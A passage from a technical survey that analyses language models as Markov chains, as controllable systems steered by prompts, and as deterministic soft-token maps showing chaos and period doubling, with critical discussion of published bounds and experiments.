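(1 − 2*m*)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1)

where ⌊*n*/*K*⌋ is the number of complete windows the model has written. The proof compares the starting points from which a given target is most and least likely. In every *K* steps, each start reaches the target with probability at least *m*, which narrows the gap between the two by a factor of 1 − 2*m* or better.

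The bound is very loose. In the example, the least likely passage needs two switches, so *m* is 0.018², or about 0.0003. The bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only after about 14,200 steps, but the chain's error actually falls below 0.01 in just over a hundred.

The bound guarantees nothing useful for a real model. The probabilities of the *V*^*K* full windows sum to one, so *m* cannot be larger than 1/*V*^*K*. For GPT-3 that limit is about 10^−9628, and the bound stays above 0.01 for more than 10^9631 tokens. The same would be true if the model picked every token uniformly at random, even though it would then reach its stationary distribution after 2,048 tokens, as soon as it had refilled the window. The paper plots the bound for three real language models with *m* set to 10^−6, which is impossible for models with vocabularies and windows that large.

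### The toy model and the role of temperature

Zekri and colleagues tested convergence on a small network with two symbols and a context window of three. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 otherwise. They then prompted the trained network with all 14 possible contexts to get the full transition matrix, and raised the matrix to a high power to find the stationary distribution. This distribution gave almost equal probability to the windows that appeared in the training data.

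At temperature 2 the chain converged within 30 steps, and at temperature 1 within 300. At 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

If every digit follows the digit rule, the windows 000 and 111 each repeat forever, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four windows follow one another in a cycle. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore have four separate loops and no unique stationary distribution. The uniqueness theorem applies only because the softmax gives wrong digits small probabilities, which connect the loops. A low temperature makes these probabilities smaller still.

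The paper draws two doubtful conclusions about real models from this theory. One is that a model should fall into a deterministic loop of repetitions once it reaches the stationary distribution. But a chain in its stationary distribution keeps moving, and the two-token chain keeps switching between its tokens. A higher temperature also speeds up convergence, so it should cause more looping if the paper is right, whereas repetition is mostly a problem at low temperatures. Slow convergence explains repetition better, since a slowly converging chain repeats itself while it is still stuck near its starting point.

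The other conclusion, that text becomes less coherent at high temperatures because the chain converges faster, is incomplete because temperature also changes the distribution the chain converges to. At a very high temperature all tokens are about equally likely, so the stationary text is noise however slowly the chain converges. For a finite chain with plain softmax sampling, the stationary distribution changes smoothly with temperature, so a change in generated text that looks abrupt must be steep rather than discontinuous.

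### Truncation, stopping and windows that never fill

The uniqueness proof assumes that every token has a positive probability in every context. Top-*k* and nucleus sampling violate this assumption because they give unlikely tokens zero probability. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption for a different kind of chain, which resamples one randomly chosen position in a text of fixed length.

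In the two-token example at temperature 1, nucleus sampling with a total of 0.95 keeps only the repeated token, whose probability of 0.982 already exceeds 0.95. AA and BB then become absorbing states, which the chain cannot leave, and the average run goes from 56 steps to infinity. There are also infinitely many stationary distributions, one for each way of dividing the probability between AA and BB. The first token determines which of the two states the chain ends up in.

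Top-*k* sampling can create larger traps. Suppose a zero and a comma are the two most likely next tokens after any text made only of zeros and commas. Under top-2 sampling, once the context window contains only these tokens, the model will never write anything else. Their order stays random, so the text does not settle into a repeating phrase.

Truncation does not always have this effect. The chain still converges to a single distribution if it can get from every full window to every other and is not forced into a cycle of fixed length. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses conditions of this kind, stated for the graph of possible transitions, to prove convergence for a family of chains. For uniqueness alone, it is enough that the chain can reach one particular window from all the others. There are 10^9628 windows, too many to check one by one, so uniqueness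 remains an assumption for a deployed model with truncated sampling.

Zekri and colleagues treat the end-of-text token like any other, so their chain continues after it, as if starting a new document. In practice, generation stops there. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if stopping counts as an absorbing state, the process is not ergodic (roughly, it cannot keep reaching all its states), because it can never leave that state. With plain softmax sampling and a finite window, the text is then certain to end eventually. The chain again has a unique stationary distribution, which puts all its probability on the finished state.

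The text may well end before the prompt stops influencing the chain. If each step in the two-token example had a 1 in 500 chance of ending the text, about 86 per cent of texts at temperature 0.5 would end before the first switch.

Many real texts also end before the window is full, so every state they pass through is transient and has a stationary probability of zero. The stationary distribution therefore describes only full windows, which an ordinary chat conversation never reaches.

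### Whether the equivalence is informative

*Transformers as Markov processes* lists several researchers who find the equivalence obvious, and leaves open whether it implies any relevant limitation. Any program with finite memory, a fixed rule and a source of random numbers is a finite Markov chain. The uniqueness theorem also applies to a network with random weights, so it cannot explain anything that a model has learned.

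The name "Markov chain" can also mislead by suggesting a traditional Markov text generator, which counts how often each word follows the previous *k* words. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) shows that with *k* = 10 such a generator copies a passage from its training text, because hardly any sequence of ten words occurs there more than once. A language model instead computes each row of its transition matrix when needed, including rows for texts that nobody has written before. The equivalence does not explain how the model computes these rows, which is the interesting part.

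Having finitely many states does impose one limitation. The past of a text can affect its future only through the current state, so for GPT-3 at most about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, of information can pass from one to the other. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* suggests that human writing may have no such limit, because a text can refer to a potentially infinite imagined world. No finite-state model can represent such a source. But the idea that human writing has no limit is a conjecture about endless texts. The 32,000-bit limit can also be calculated from the window size without mentioning Markov chains.

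The best case for the formalism is the paper's work on generalisation. GPT-3 trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, while its matrix has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, so it has to fill in nearly all of them without having seen an example. Zekri and colleagues bound the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of real language. The distance adds up the absolute differences over the vocabulary, so it is never more than 2. If the model fits its *N* training tokens perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average distance is at most

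(2*B*/√*N*) × √ln(2/δ), where *B* = 2‖Γ‖ × √max(ln *V* + 2*U*/*T*, ln(1/*c*))

Here *U* is an upper limit on the size of the network's last matrix, *T* is the temperature, *c* is the smallest probability that any token has in real language, and ‖Γ‖ measures how strongly the training sequences depend on one another. Quadrupling the training text halves the bound.

The researchers had no access to the training data, so they left out ‖Γ‖ and *c* when they calculated the bound for real models. For Llama 7B, which was trained on 10^12 tokens, this gives about 0.016 at δ = 0.05. Leaving out ‖Γ‖ amounts to setting it to 1, its value for independent sequences. But the sequences in the theorem are overlapping windows of the same text, so changing one token changes all *K* windows that contain it. By the paper's definition, ‖Γ‖ is then at least about *K*, so for any window longer than about 130 tokens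 the bound exceeds 2 and is uninformative. A more careful proof might reduce this factor of *K*.

The paper also compares the predicted errors of eight Llama and Gemma models with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Within each family, models with lower predicted errors tend to score higher. But without ‖Γ‖ and *c*, the prediction depends mainly on vocabulary size, embedding length and the amount of training text, so the correlation may mostly reflect that models trained on more text do better. The formula predicts a smaller error for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 because the smaller model has shorter embeddings and the same vocabulary size and amount of training text.

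Other experiments tested how well models learn a Markov chain from a prompt. The researchers showed models a sequence of states from a random three-state chain and compared their predictions for the next state with the true probabilities. In theory the error should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence's length. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B stayed close to this rate, but the Llama 2 models did not. On a 700-state chain made from a random walk, Gemma 2B beat the standard method of counting transitions. But the models did poorly on random chains of more than nine states, so Gemma's success probably came from the regular structure of the walk, in which nearby numbers tend to follow one another. These experiments do not test whether a model's own output converges, which the paper tests only on the toy network.

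Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of a chain and looked for a more manageable state. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) treat single tokens as states, an approximation they use to teach a model new words. Each new word adds a row to the matrix without changing the existing rows, so nothing is forgotten in the idealised model. They prove that the number of examples needed to learn a word grows in proportion to the number of existing tokens whose behaviour it combines. The proof assumes that every probability is either zero or above a fixed minimum. They cite top-*k* truncation as a reason to accept this assumption, although the same truncation undermines the uniqueness theorem.

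Others treat a whole call to the model as one step of the chain. Geng (2026) does this for repeated rewriting in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) uses such a chain to prove that a model that repeatedly proposes network settings will eventually find the best ones. The theory of a chain's long-run behavior is more useful here because the program saves the best proposal so far and needs to reach the optimum only once.

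*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) also groups outputs into coarse states and estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It reports that agents built on several models often satisfy detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium, in which moves from one state to another are as frequent as moves back. The chain of token windows cannot have this property because, in the two-token matrix for example, AA can become AB in one step but AB cannot become AA. Any detailed balance is therefore a property of the coarse states, and no one could have predicted it from the equivalence that Zekri and colleagues proved.

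## The view of a language model as a controllable system

Control theory, which grew out of engineering problems such as keeping an aircraft on course, studies systems whose input someone can choose. The outputs that some choice of input can produce from a given starting state are called the reachable set. For a language model, the input is usually text that a user adds. Control theorists study what a prompt can do before its influence fades, while the theorems about Markov chains describe generation after that point.

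### A language model with an input

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the system's state as the whole text so far. At each step the input is either a token, which the system appends to the text, or nothing, in which case the model generates a token and appends that. The output is the last few tokens of the text.

A language model differs in three ways from the systems in control textbooks, which usually follow differential equations. Its text changes one token at a time, whereas a car's speed, for example, varies continuously. The text also keeps growing, while the speed remains a single number. Finally, the user and the model take turns writing on the same sequence, whereas the driver and the slope of the road act on the car at the same time.

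The user's input and the model's output are part of the same sequence, so a user could "reach" any output by typing it. Bhargava and colleagues exclude this solution and count only what the model writes immediately after the input. They also assume greedy decoding. Under plain softmax sampling, every text would count as reachable, even if its probability were tiny.

A system is output controllable if every output is reachable from every starting state. Nobody could check this for all possible texts, so the paper proposes a measure that uses a dataset of starting texts, each paired with a target output. The model is *k*-ε controllable on that dataset if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most *k* tokens makes it produce the target. For example, if the starting text is "The cat sat on the" and the target is "roof", a prompt succeeds if placing it before "The cat"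 makes "roof" the most likely next token. The researchers put the prompt first so that the target would directly continue the starting text.

### A limit on one attention layer

The paper's theorem concerns a single attention layer. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If the prompt's tokens receive total weight *w*, the output is *w* times the weighted average of the prompt's vectors plus (1 − *w*) times the output the layer would give without the prompt.

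Suppose someone wants the output at that position to equal a particular target vector. Let *s* be the length of the part of the no-prompt output that lies at right angles to the target. The prompt has to cancel what remains of this part, which has length (1 − *w*)*s*. It cannot do so if its vectors are too short or attract too little weight. Bhargava and colleagues show that the target is unreachable if

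*s* > *k* × (*e*^α / *g*) × σ_v *M_u*, where α = σ_q σ_key *M_u* *M_x* / √*d*

Here *k* is the number of prompt tokens, *M_u* and *M_x* are the greatest lengths of the input vectors in the prompt and the starting text respectively, and *d* is the number of entries in the vectors that attention compares. Each σ is the largest singular value of one of the layer's weight matrices, which is the most that matrix can stretch any vector. So σ_v limits the size of what the prompt contributes, while σ_q and σ_key limit how much attention the prompt can receive. Finally, *g* is the attention that the position gives to the starting text, before the weights are scaled to add up to one.

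As an invented example, let *g* be 20, σ_v *M_u* be 1 and *s* be 0.5. If α is 1, each prompt token adds 0.136 to the right-hand side, so no prompt of three tokens or fewer can reach the target. If α is 5, each token adds 7.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out any prompt. The bound can be very loose because α is calculated as if the prompt's vectors lined up perfectly with whatever attracts most attention.

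The theorem holds the weights and the starting text's vectors fixed. In a full network, the starting text's vectors are fixed only in the first layer, because the prompt changes them before they reach later layers. The theorem also leaves out the computation between attention layers. It concerns exact vectors, whereas a whole region of final hidden states can give the same top token, so proving that one layer cannot produce a certain vector does not prove that a model cannot produce a certain token. The formula implies that a larger *g* makes targets harder to reach, since more attention to the starting text leaves less for the prompt, although the paper's appendix suggests that a larger *g* may make them easier to reach.

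### Experiments on a single token

Bhargava and colleagues tested three models on passages from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. An automated search repeatedly altered a prompt of up to ten tokens and kept changes that made the target more likely. The table gives the share of targets that the search made the model's top choice, as reported in the paper's last version.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
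|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Any of the 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens for each of the smaller models and 500 for the largest. It is the easiest test, since the actual next token is often already the model's top choice. The second row uses only 25 passages for the smaller models and 10 for the largest, with 75 targets each. The third uses 616 pairs.

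All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. A few tokens could still be unreachable with any prompt. Because logits are linear in the final hidden state, a token whose weights are an average of other tokens' weights can never have the highest logit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) discusses this kind of limit but says that real models can probably predict every token.

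The target token's original probability was a poor predictor of how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely next token. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will be unlikely under others. But Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 1.8 × 10^19 four-token prompts, so we learn little about the effect of a typical prompt from a search that finds one effective prompt.

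### Control over meanings

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had already asked in *Taming AI Bots* whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, which might include "It is raining" and "Rain is falling". They count a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful target, some input makes the model almost certain to reach it.

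This definition is closer to what users want than control over exact tokens. But it excludes gibberish, and Bhargava and colleagues object that a practical theory must include the strange inputs and outputs a real system might encounter.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that chatbots are controllable, but their argument depends on strong assumptions. They model a conversation as a sliding window in which the user and the model alternate tokens. They prove that the latest tokens can be controlled if, with the rest of the window fixed, each possible output of the model corresponds to exactly one choice of a particular earlier token. This is implausible for ordinary tokens. For example, a model would probably output "Paris" after both "The capital of France is" and "Our capital of France is". A model that violates the condition might still be controllable, but their theorem would not apply to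 it.

To connect the theorem to real models, the paper postulates that a well-trained model is effectively one-to-one over meanings. It calls this postulate the "most fragile element" of the analysis and says that it cannot currently be tested. The definition of "well-trained" also has a gap, because it formally requires only that every sufficiently likely sentence be meaningful. A model that always writes "Hello." meets this requirement but can reach only one sentence. The experiments test whether models can judge complete texts as human raters do, but not whether the models are controllable.

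They point out that the developer also has inputs, such as extra instructions in the context, and could use them to steer a conversation away from toxic text, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

### Tests with ordinary requests

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) test three properties separately: reachability from a given start; controllability, which requires the same outputs to be reachable from every start; and calibration, or how closely the output follows the request. They draw requests at random instead of searching for the best prompt, and measure a property of the replies, such as formality.

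Their method comes with a statistical guarantee that needs no assumptions about the model's internals. Divide the scale of possible outputs into *N* bins. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing every bin that random requests hit with probability *p* or more, one needs at least *N* samples and at least

ln(δ/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With ten bins and *p* and δ both 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. A bin that never appears is probably rare under the chosen requests, but an unusual prompt might still reach it. These results can therefore be much worse than those of Bhargava and colleagues without contradicting them.

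In the main experiment, the researchers asked three chat models to write a story at a given formality, which a separate network scored from 0 to 1. After each reply, the model received a user message with the requested and measured scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The researchers made 204 runs from each of 61 conversation openings. Without examples in the request, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B covered only 57 per cent. The models also often overshot the requested score despite the feedback.

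In tests without examples on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose with model size. Yet even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. It could produce most levels of formality but did not reliably produce the one requested. Results also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfect when asked for an odd or even number or a string of a given length.

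The test for controllability is stricter than its definition. By definition, a formality level is controllable if at least 90 per cent of starts can reach it, but the estimate keeps only levels that all 61 sampled starts reached. Ignoring sampling error within each start, a level that 95 per cent of starts can reach has only about a 4 per cent chance of being kept. The paper is therefore wrong when it says in a footnote that the estimate never omits a controllable level. Covering the whole scale is a demanding requirement for a model, and a gap in coverage could be due to a single difficult start.

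People also have trouble finding prompts that produce the output they want. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked users to reproduce outputs that a model had already produced. The model could therefore produce every target, but users did poorly with both language models and image generators.

Prompts are only one kind of input. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews others, including edits to a model's weights and changes to its hidden states during generation. A sampler can also use feedback to keep surprisal near a chosen value.

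### From one token to a long text

A single token can matter a lot, as when an answer begins with "Yes" or "No". But a prompt that produces the right first token may not produce the right second one, and a long target text needs one prompt that produces every token correctly.

Under greedy decoding, each combination of prompt and starting text gives exactly one continuation. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows 65,536^10 prompts of ten tokens and 65,536^20 texts of twenty tokens, so from any given starting text these prompts can reach at most about one in 10^48 of the texts. The success with single tokens therefore cannot extend to arbitrary texts without longer prompts. Nearly all the twenty-token texts are gibberish, however, so we cannot infer from this count how many ordinary passages are reachable.

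Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a similar limit for soft prompts, which consist of freely chosen vectors instead of tokens. A computer stores these vectors with limited precision, so it can distinguish only finitely many. For *m* vectors of *d* numbers each, with maximum length *r* and precision ε, some texts become unreachable once their length exceeds

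*m* × *d* × ln(1 + 2*r*/ε) / ln *V*

where *V* is the vocabulary size. Beyond that length, each further token divides the guaranteed upper limit on the reachable share by *V*.

One test of the prediction kept each model's weights fixed and optimised up to five vectors to make the model write an exact target, either a passage from a book or a string of random tokens. For a given number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a critical target length and then fell sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was greater for book passages than for random strings. The theory predicted this pattern much better than it predicted the lengths themselves. The simplest form of its bound allowed lengths about 8 to 20 times those measured, and a refined form allowed about 5 to 11 times.

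These experiments probably overstate what a user can do with a prompt of the same length, because a free vector can carry far more information than a token. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that common transformer designs can almost always produce any desired output vectors, but the required input vectors need not correspond to any tokens.

The counting limit still applies to sampling if the user wants near-certainty. Meyer and colleagues note that a text with a probability above one half must also be the greedy output, because each of its tokens then has a probability above one half. The limit therefore applies to exact sentences under the standard of Soatto and colleagues. Meanings could be easier to control, since many sentences can share a meaning.

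### Why a steerable system can be stable

Controllability concerns what a chosen input can make a system do, while stability concerns how the system behaves after a disturbance if nobody intervenes. Neither property implies the other, as can be seen in simple systems whose state is a single number *x* and whose input is *u*.

| Rule for the next *x* | Left alone | What an input can do |
|---|---|---|
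| 0.5*x* | Returns to 0 | Nothing |
| 0.5*x* + *u* | Returns to 0 | Reach any value in one step |
| 2*x* | Moves away from 0 | Nothing |
| 2*x* + *u* | Moves away from 0 | Reach any value in one step |

Under the second rule, an input of 8 takes the state from 4 to 10. If the input then stops, the state falls to 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero.

The two-token chain from the Markov analysis behaves similarly. At temperature 0.25 its runs last for millions of steps, but a user who types the other token once will almost certainly start an equally long run of that token. Likewise, a persona that one well-chosen message can replace might still recover from smaller disturbances.

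Bhargava and colleagues searched for the input with the greatest effect on the next token. They did not measure how a tiny difference grows, so the short prompts they found are not evidence of chaos.

Feedback can make a stable system unstable. If a controller tries to hold the second system at zero by setting *u* to −2*x*, the next state is −1.5*x*, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. A weaker correction of −0.5*x* would have brought the state to zero in one step. The overshooting that Cheng and colleagues observed is a milder form of the same problem, and it depends on the user's corrections as well as on the model. Soatto and colleagues leave open whether training is stable when models learn in a loop from their own judgements of complete sentences. They think cycles or a collapse in variety could prevent such training from succeeding.

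## The view of a language model as a deterministic map

A user's input and a sampler's random draws both affect how a generated text develops. Jones removes both by fixing the prompt and feeding back one soft token (an average embedding) at a time. Terms such as fixed point, basin and Lyapunov exponent therefore keep their textbook definitions. This does not establish how far findings about the loop apply to ordinary generated text.

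### Reasoning with soft tokens

The loop simplifies a method proposed for reasoning models. Such a model normally writes its intermediate steps as tokens, and choosing one token discards the alternatives. *Soft Thinking* (2025) introduced a method that feeds back soft tokens instead, in the hope that a mixture can carry several lines of reasoning at once. The method needs no extra training, and the paper reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning on mathematics and coding tests. As *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) explains, the program drops unlikely tokens before it computes the average. It returns to ordinary tokens for the answer when the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning.

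Jones averages over the whole vocabulary because dropping tokens would make the rule's output jump whenever a token entered or left the list of kept tokens. The context in Soft Thinking grows, but Jones keeps only the latest soft token, so a state in his loop can recur.

### The map and its second control

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state *x* is a vector of 896 numbers. The network reads the prompt and then *x*, and produces the logits *z*(*x*). The next state is

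*F*(*x*) = Σ_t *p_t e_t*, where *p* = softmax(*z*(*x*)/*T*)

and *e_t* is the embedding of token *t*. Every value of *F* is an average of embeddings, so it lies in the smallest convex region that contains them all. This region is bounded, and a trajectory never leaves it after the first step. By a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, a continuous map of such a region into itself has at least one fixed point. Here that is a soft token that the model reproduces exactly, although it may be unstable.

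Besides the temperature, Jones varies the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states after a middle layer. His main steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states of eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. A strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7 per cent as long as a typical hidden state.

### Three factors in the derivative

Whether small differences grow depends on the map's derivative, a matrix that converts a tiny change in the current state into the resulting change in the next one. If a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, as Qwen2.5-0.5B does, the derivative is

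*DF*(*x*) = (1/*T*) × Σ_*p* × *J*(*x*)

*J*(*x*) is the network's Jacobian, which gives the change in the final hidden state when the soft token changes slightly. Σ_*p* is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. It is large when the model divides its probability among tokens with very different embeddings, and a small change in the logits then moves the average embedding a long way. It is zero when one token has all the probability. The factor 1/*T* appears because the probabilities are more sensitive to the logits at lower temperatures.

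In an invented example, two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings, 1 and −1, and the network passes its input through unchanged. The logits are then *x* and −*x*, and the map is *F*(*x*) = tanh(*x*/*T*), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The covariance is just the variance, 1 − *F*(*x*)², and the network's Jacobian is 1.

| Temperature | Slope at *x* = 0 | Attracting fixed points | Slope at those points |
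|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.958 and 0.958 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.9993 and 0.9993 | 0.005 |

At temperature 2, every starting mixture approaches an equal blend of the two tokens. At temperature 0.5, the equal blend is unstable, and the token that starts with more weight ends up with about 98 per cent of the total weight.

The derivative at a single step can be misleading in 896 dimensions. Jones found that each step along one attracting loop of eight states stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21. But every direction shrinks over the whole loop, because later steps compress what earlier steps stretched.

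### High and low temperatures

The single fixed point at high temperature is a general result. Numbers in an interval of length *D* have a variance of at most *D*²/4, which they reach when half are at each end. So if *D* is the greatest distance between any two embeddings, Σ_*p* cannot stretch a change by more than *D*²/4. Let *L* be the most that the network can stretch a change in any permitted state. Above the temperature

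*T** = *D*²*L*/4

every step brings any two states closer together. Two fixed points would have to stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one, and every trajectory approaches it. In the two-token example *D* is 2 and *L* is 1, so the threshold is exactly 1.

For the real model, this threshold is much too high to show where chaos begins. *D* is 1.21, but the largest stretching Jones measured in the network puts *T** at 2,700 or more. In four long sweeps without steering, he found no chaos above a temperature of about 1.9.

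At low temperatures 1/*T* is large, but the leading token takes almost all the probability and the covariance shrinks faster than 1/*T* grows. The loop then approaches greedy decoding with a memory of one token, which must eventually repeat because the vocabulary is finite. This argument fails near a tie between two tokens with different embeddings, where the slope grows like 1/*T*, as it does at *x* = 0 in the table, so a low temperature does not rule out chaos everywhere. In the four sweeps, the chaotic temperatures lay between about 0.63 and 1.9, and some temperatures in that range gave periodic behaviour.

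### Why the loop cannot cycle without the network

The two-token map never alternates between its tokens, and Jones proves that the same is true for any vocabulary if the network passes its input straight to the output and the embeddings are shared. The loop is then identical to a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory that settles on stored patterns. Define the energy of a state as

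*V*(*x*) = ½|*x*|² − *T* ln Σ_t exp(*e_t* · *x*/*T*)

Each step lowers *V* by at least half the squared length of the step. Cycles are therefore impossible, because a cycle would have to return *V* to its starting value. Chaotic wandering is also impossible, because *V* cannot fall without limit and so the steps must shrink towards zero.

A network can break this rule. If the network in the two-token example reverses the sign of its input, the map becomes tanh(−*x*/*T*), and at temperature 0.5 the state alternates between 0.958 and −0.958. The proof also fails for models whose output vectors are separate from their input embeddings, such as Llama-3.1-8B. In such a model, the state could alternate between two tokens even without a network, if each token's output vector pointed toward the other's embedding.

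### Where chaos appears

The measurements come from a preprint by a single author, Jones, dated 19 October 2026. Jones directed AI coding agents that wrote and ran the code, checked results and drafted text. He reviewed the work and takes full responsibility for it. Searches of the web and news found no reply or outside replication, though they may have missed recent preprints. Within the project, a second implementation of the network reproduced the chaos at two settings, with exponents of 0.098 and 0.354, compared with 0.113 and 0.359 in the first. Jones has published the code and records, so others can repeat the calculations.

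For each combination of steering strength and temperature, the program discards the first 300 steps and measures the next 300. It runs a second trajectory 10^−6 away from the first, resets the gap to that size after every step, and estimates the Lyapunov exponent by averaging the logarithm of the gap's growth factor per step. A setting counts as chaotic if this exponent exceeds 0.001 and the state does not repeat with any period up to 32.

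In the main map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.1 per cent of the 512 × 512 settings met this criterion. A trajectory can run for a long time before it enters a loop, so Jones ran a random sample of 192 chaotic settings for 100,000 steps. Of these, 143 (74 per cent) had still not entered a loop by the end. In a scan of a somewhat wider area, 54 per cent of settings were chaotic, and 176 of 192 had not entered a loop after 100,000 steps. He chose these areas after inspecting earlier scans, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common chaos is in the model generally. Over a much broader range, with steering in both directions and temperatures from 0.1 to 2, only 7 per cent of settings were chaotic.

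The survey of model sizes covers fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Without steering, changing the temperature alone produced chaos in eleven of fourteen dense models, which use all their weights for every token. With steering, 20.8 per cent of the settings scanned in Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but Jones confirmed chaos in only six of 1,024 settings in Qwen2.5-72B. Chaos therefore occurs in both small and large models, although it can be rare in a large one.

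The prompt and the steering vector did not need meaningful content to produce chaos. Three random steering vectors made between 7.6 and 12.5 per cent of one area chaotic, compared with 6.8 per cent for the philosophical vector. In another test, chaos appeared with all 19 prompts, including three that each consisted of a single random vector, but the settings that produced it varied with the prompt.

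To find out how steering causes chaos, Jones measured how much the network and the readout each contribute to the growth of small differences. The readout turns the final hidden state into the next soft token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the readout stretched relative differences about 13 times more per step at chaotic settings than at nearly unsteered ones with the same temperature, while the network's contribution hardly changed. So with shared embeddings, the network makes chaos possible, but the extra growth under steering comes mostly from the readout, where several tokens compete. The result was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering only the readout may have had no effect.

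### Loops of text as attractors

Many of the non-chaotic settings produce loops that one can read as text by printing the most probable token at each step. At a temperature of about 0.7 and a steering strength of 0.0642, one loop cycles through three states whose most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence", so the text repeats "The existence" in one paragraph after another. Starting from a different soft token at the same settings produces "is it is it" without end. The two loops are attractors with separate basins in the strict sense.

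The soft tokens on these loops are still mixtures. "Existence" is the most probable token at its step, but its probability is only 0.21. The "is it" loop depends on blending "it" with "there" and "is" with "'s", so it would not exist under greedy decoding at any steering strength Jones tested.

Printed tokens can also repeat when the underlying state is chaotic, so they are not enough to establish that a state is periodic. Along one line of 1,400 settings, 182 were chaotic, and in 65 of these the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps measured. In the strongest case, a double line break was the most probable token at every seventh step, but its probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254.

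### Period doubling

As the growth rate in the logistic map increases, the period of its attractor doubles repeatedly. The doublings occur at growth rates of 3, 3.449, 3.544 and 3.564, and the gaps between them shrink by factors of 4.75 and 4.66. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered that these factors approach 4.6692 for a wide class of maps with a smooth hump. Chaos begins beyond the growth rate to which the doublings converge.

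The period of the "The existence" loop doubles in the same way as the steering is changed. Jones located nine doublings, from period 3 to period 1,536. The seven ratios are 14.93, 3.124, 4.4988, 4.6208, 4.6618, 4.6673 and 4.6688. The last is within 0.008 per cent of Feigenbaum's constant and, allowing for numerical error, lies between 4.6685 and 4.6692. In a second cascade, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last ratio was 4.665.

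This is good evidence that, near these loops, the 896-dimensional map behaves almost like a one-dimensional map. At the later doublings, differences in all but one direction nearly vanish within one cycle. But the constant is the same for very different systems, so it isn't evidence of how the model represents language.

### Forecasting slow passages

Other loops end at a fold, where an attracting loop meets an unstable one and both disappear. At a temperature of 0.77, the "is it" loop disappears in this way when the steering strength rises past 0.0628. A trajectory just beyond the fold still slows down near the place where the loop used to be. If *v* is the position along the critical direction and ε is the distance past the fold, each trip round the former loop changes *v* approximately by

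*v*(next) = *v* + 4.834 ε + 25.43 *v*²

Jones calculated both coefficients from the network's derivatives rather than fitting them to trajectories. With ε at 0.00001, a trip moves the state by 0.00005 at the slowest point. The formula predicts 71 trips to cross the slow stretch, and the model took 71. With ε at 0.000003, the predicted and actual counts were both 144.

Jones then tested forecasts at four new folds, recording each forecast before running the trajectories. A smooth approximation to the formula came within one trip of the result in 42 of 48 cases. That count is slightly generous, because he made the approximation his main forecast only after it had succeeded in all of the first 24 cases as the secondary one. The forecasts designated as primary at the time succeeded in 23 of the first 24 cases and 18 of the last 24, or 41 in total. Neither set of 24 met his criterion that every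 forecast be within one trip. The smooth approximation's six misses were all at one fold, where trajectories passed 3 to 5 per cent faster than predicted.

These are still unusually strong results for this field. The formula predicts how long the model's soft output will nearly repeat itself, using only local properties of the network. But someone must first find the fold, and the forecast covers only the slow passage, not the path that follows.

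### Loops proved to exist

A computer simulation can produce a loop that exists only because of rounding. Interval arithmetic avoids this by replacing every number with a range that must contain the exact value. With this method, Jones proved that the full map of Qwen2.5-0.5B has an attracting loop of period eight. At another setting, he proved that the "is it" and "The existence" loops both exist and attract nearby states.

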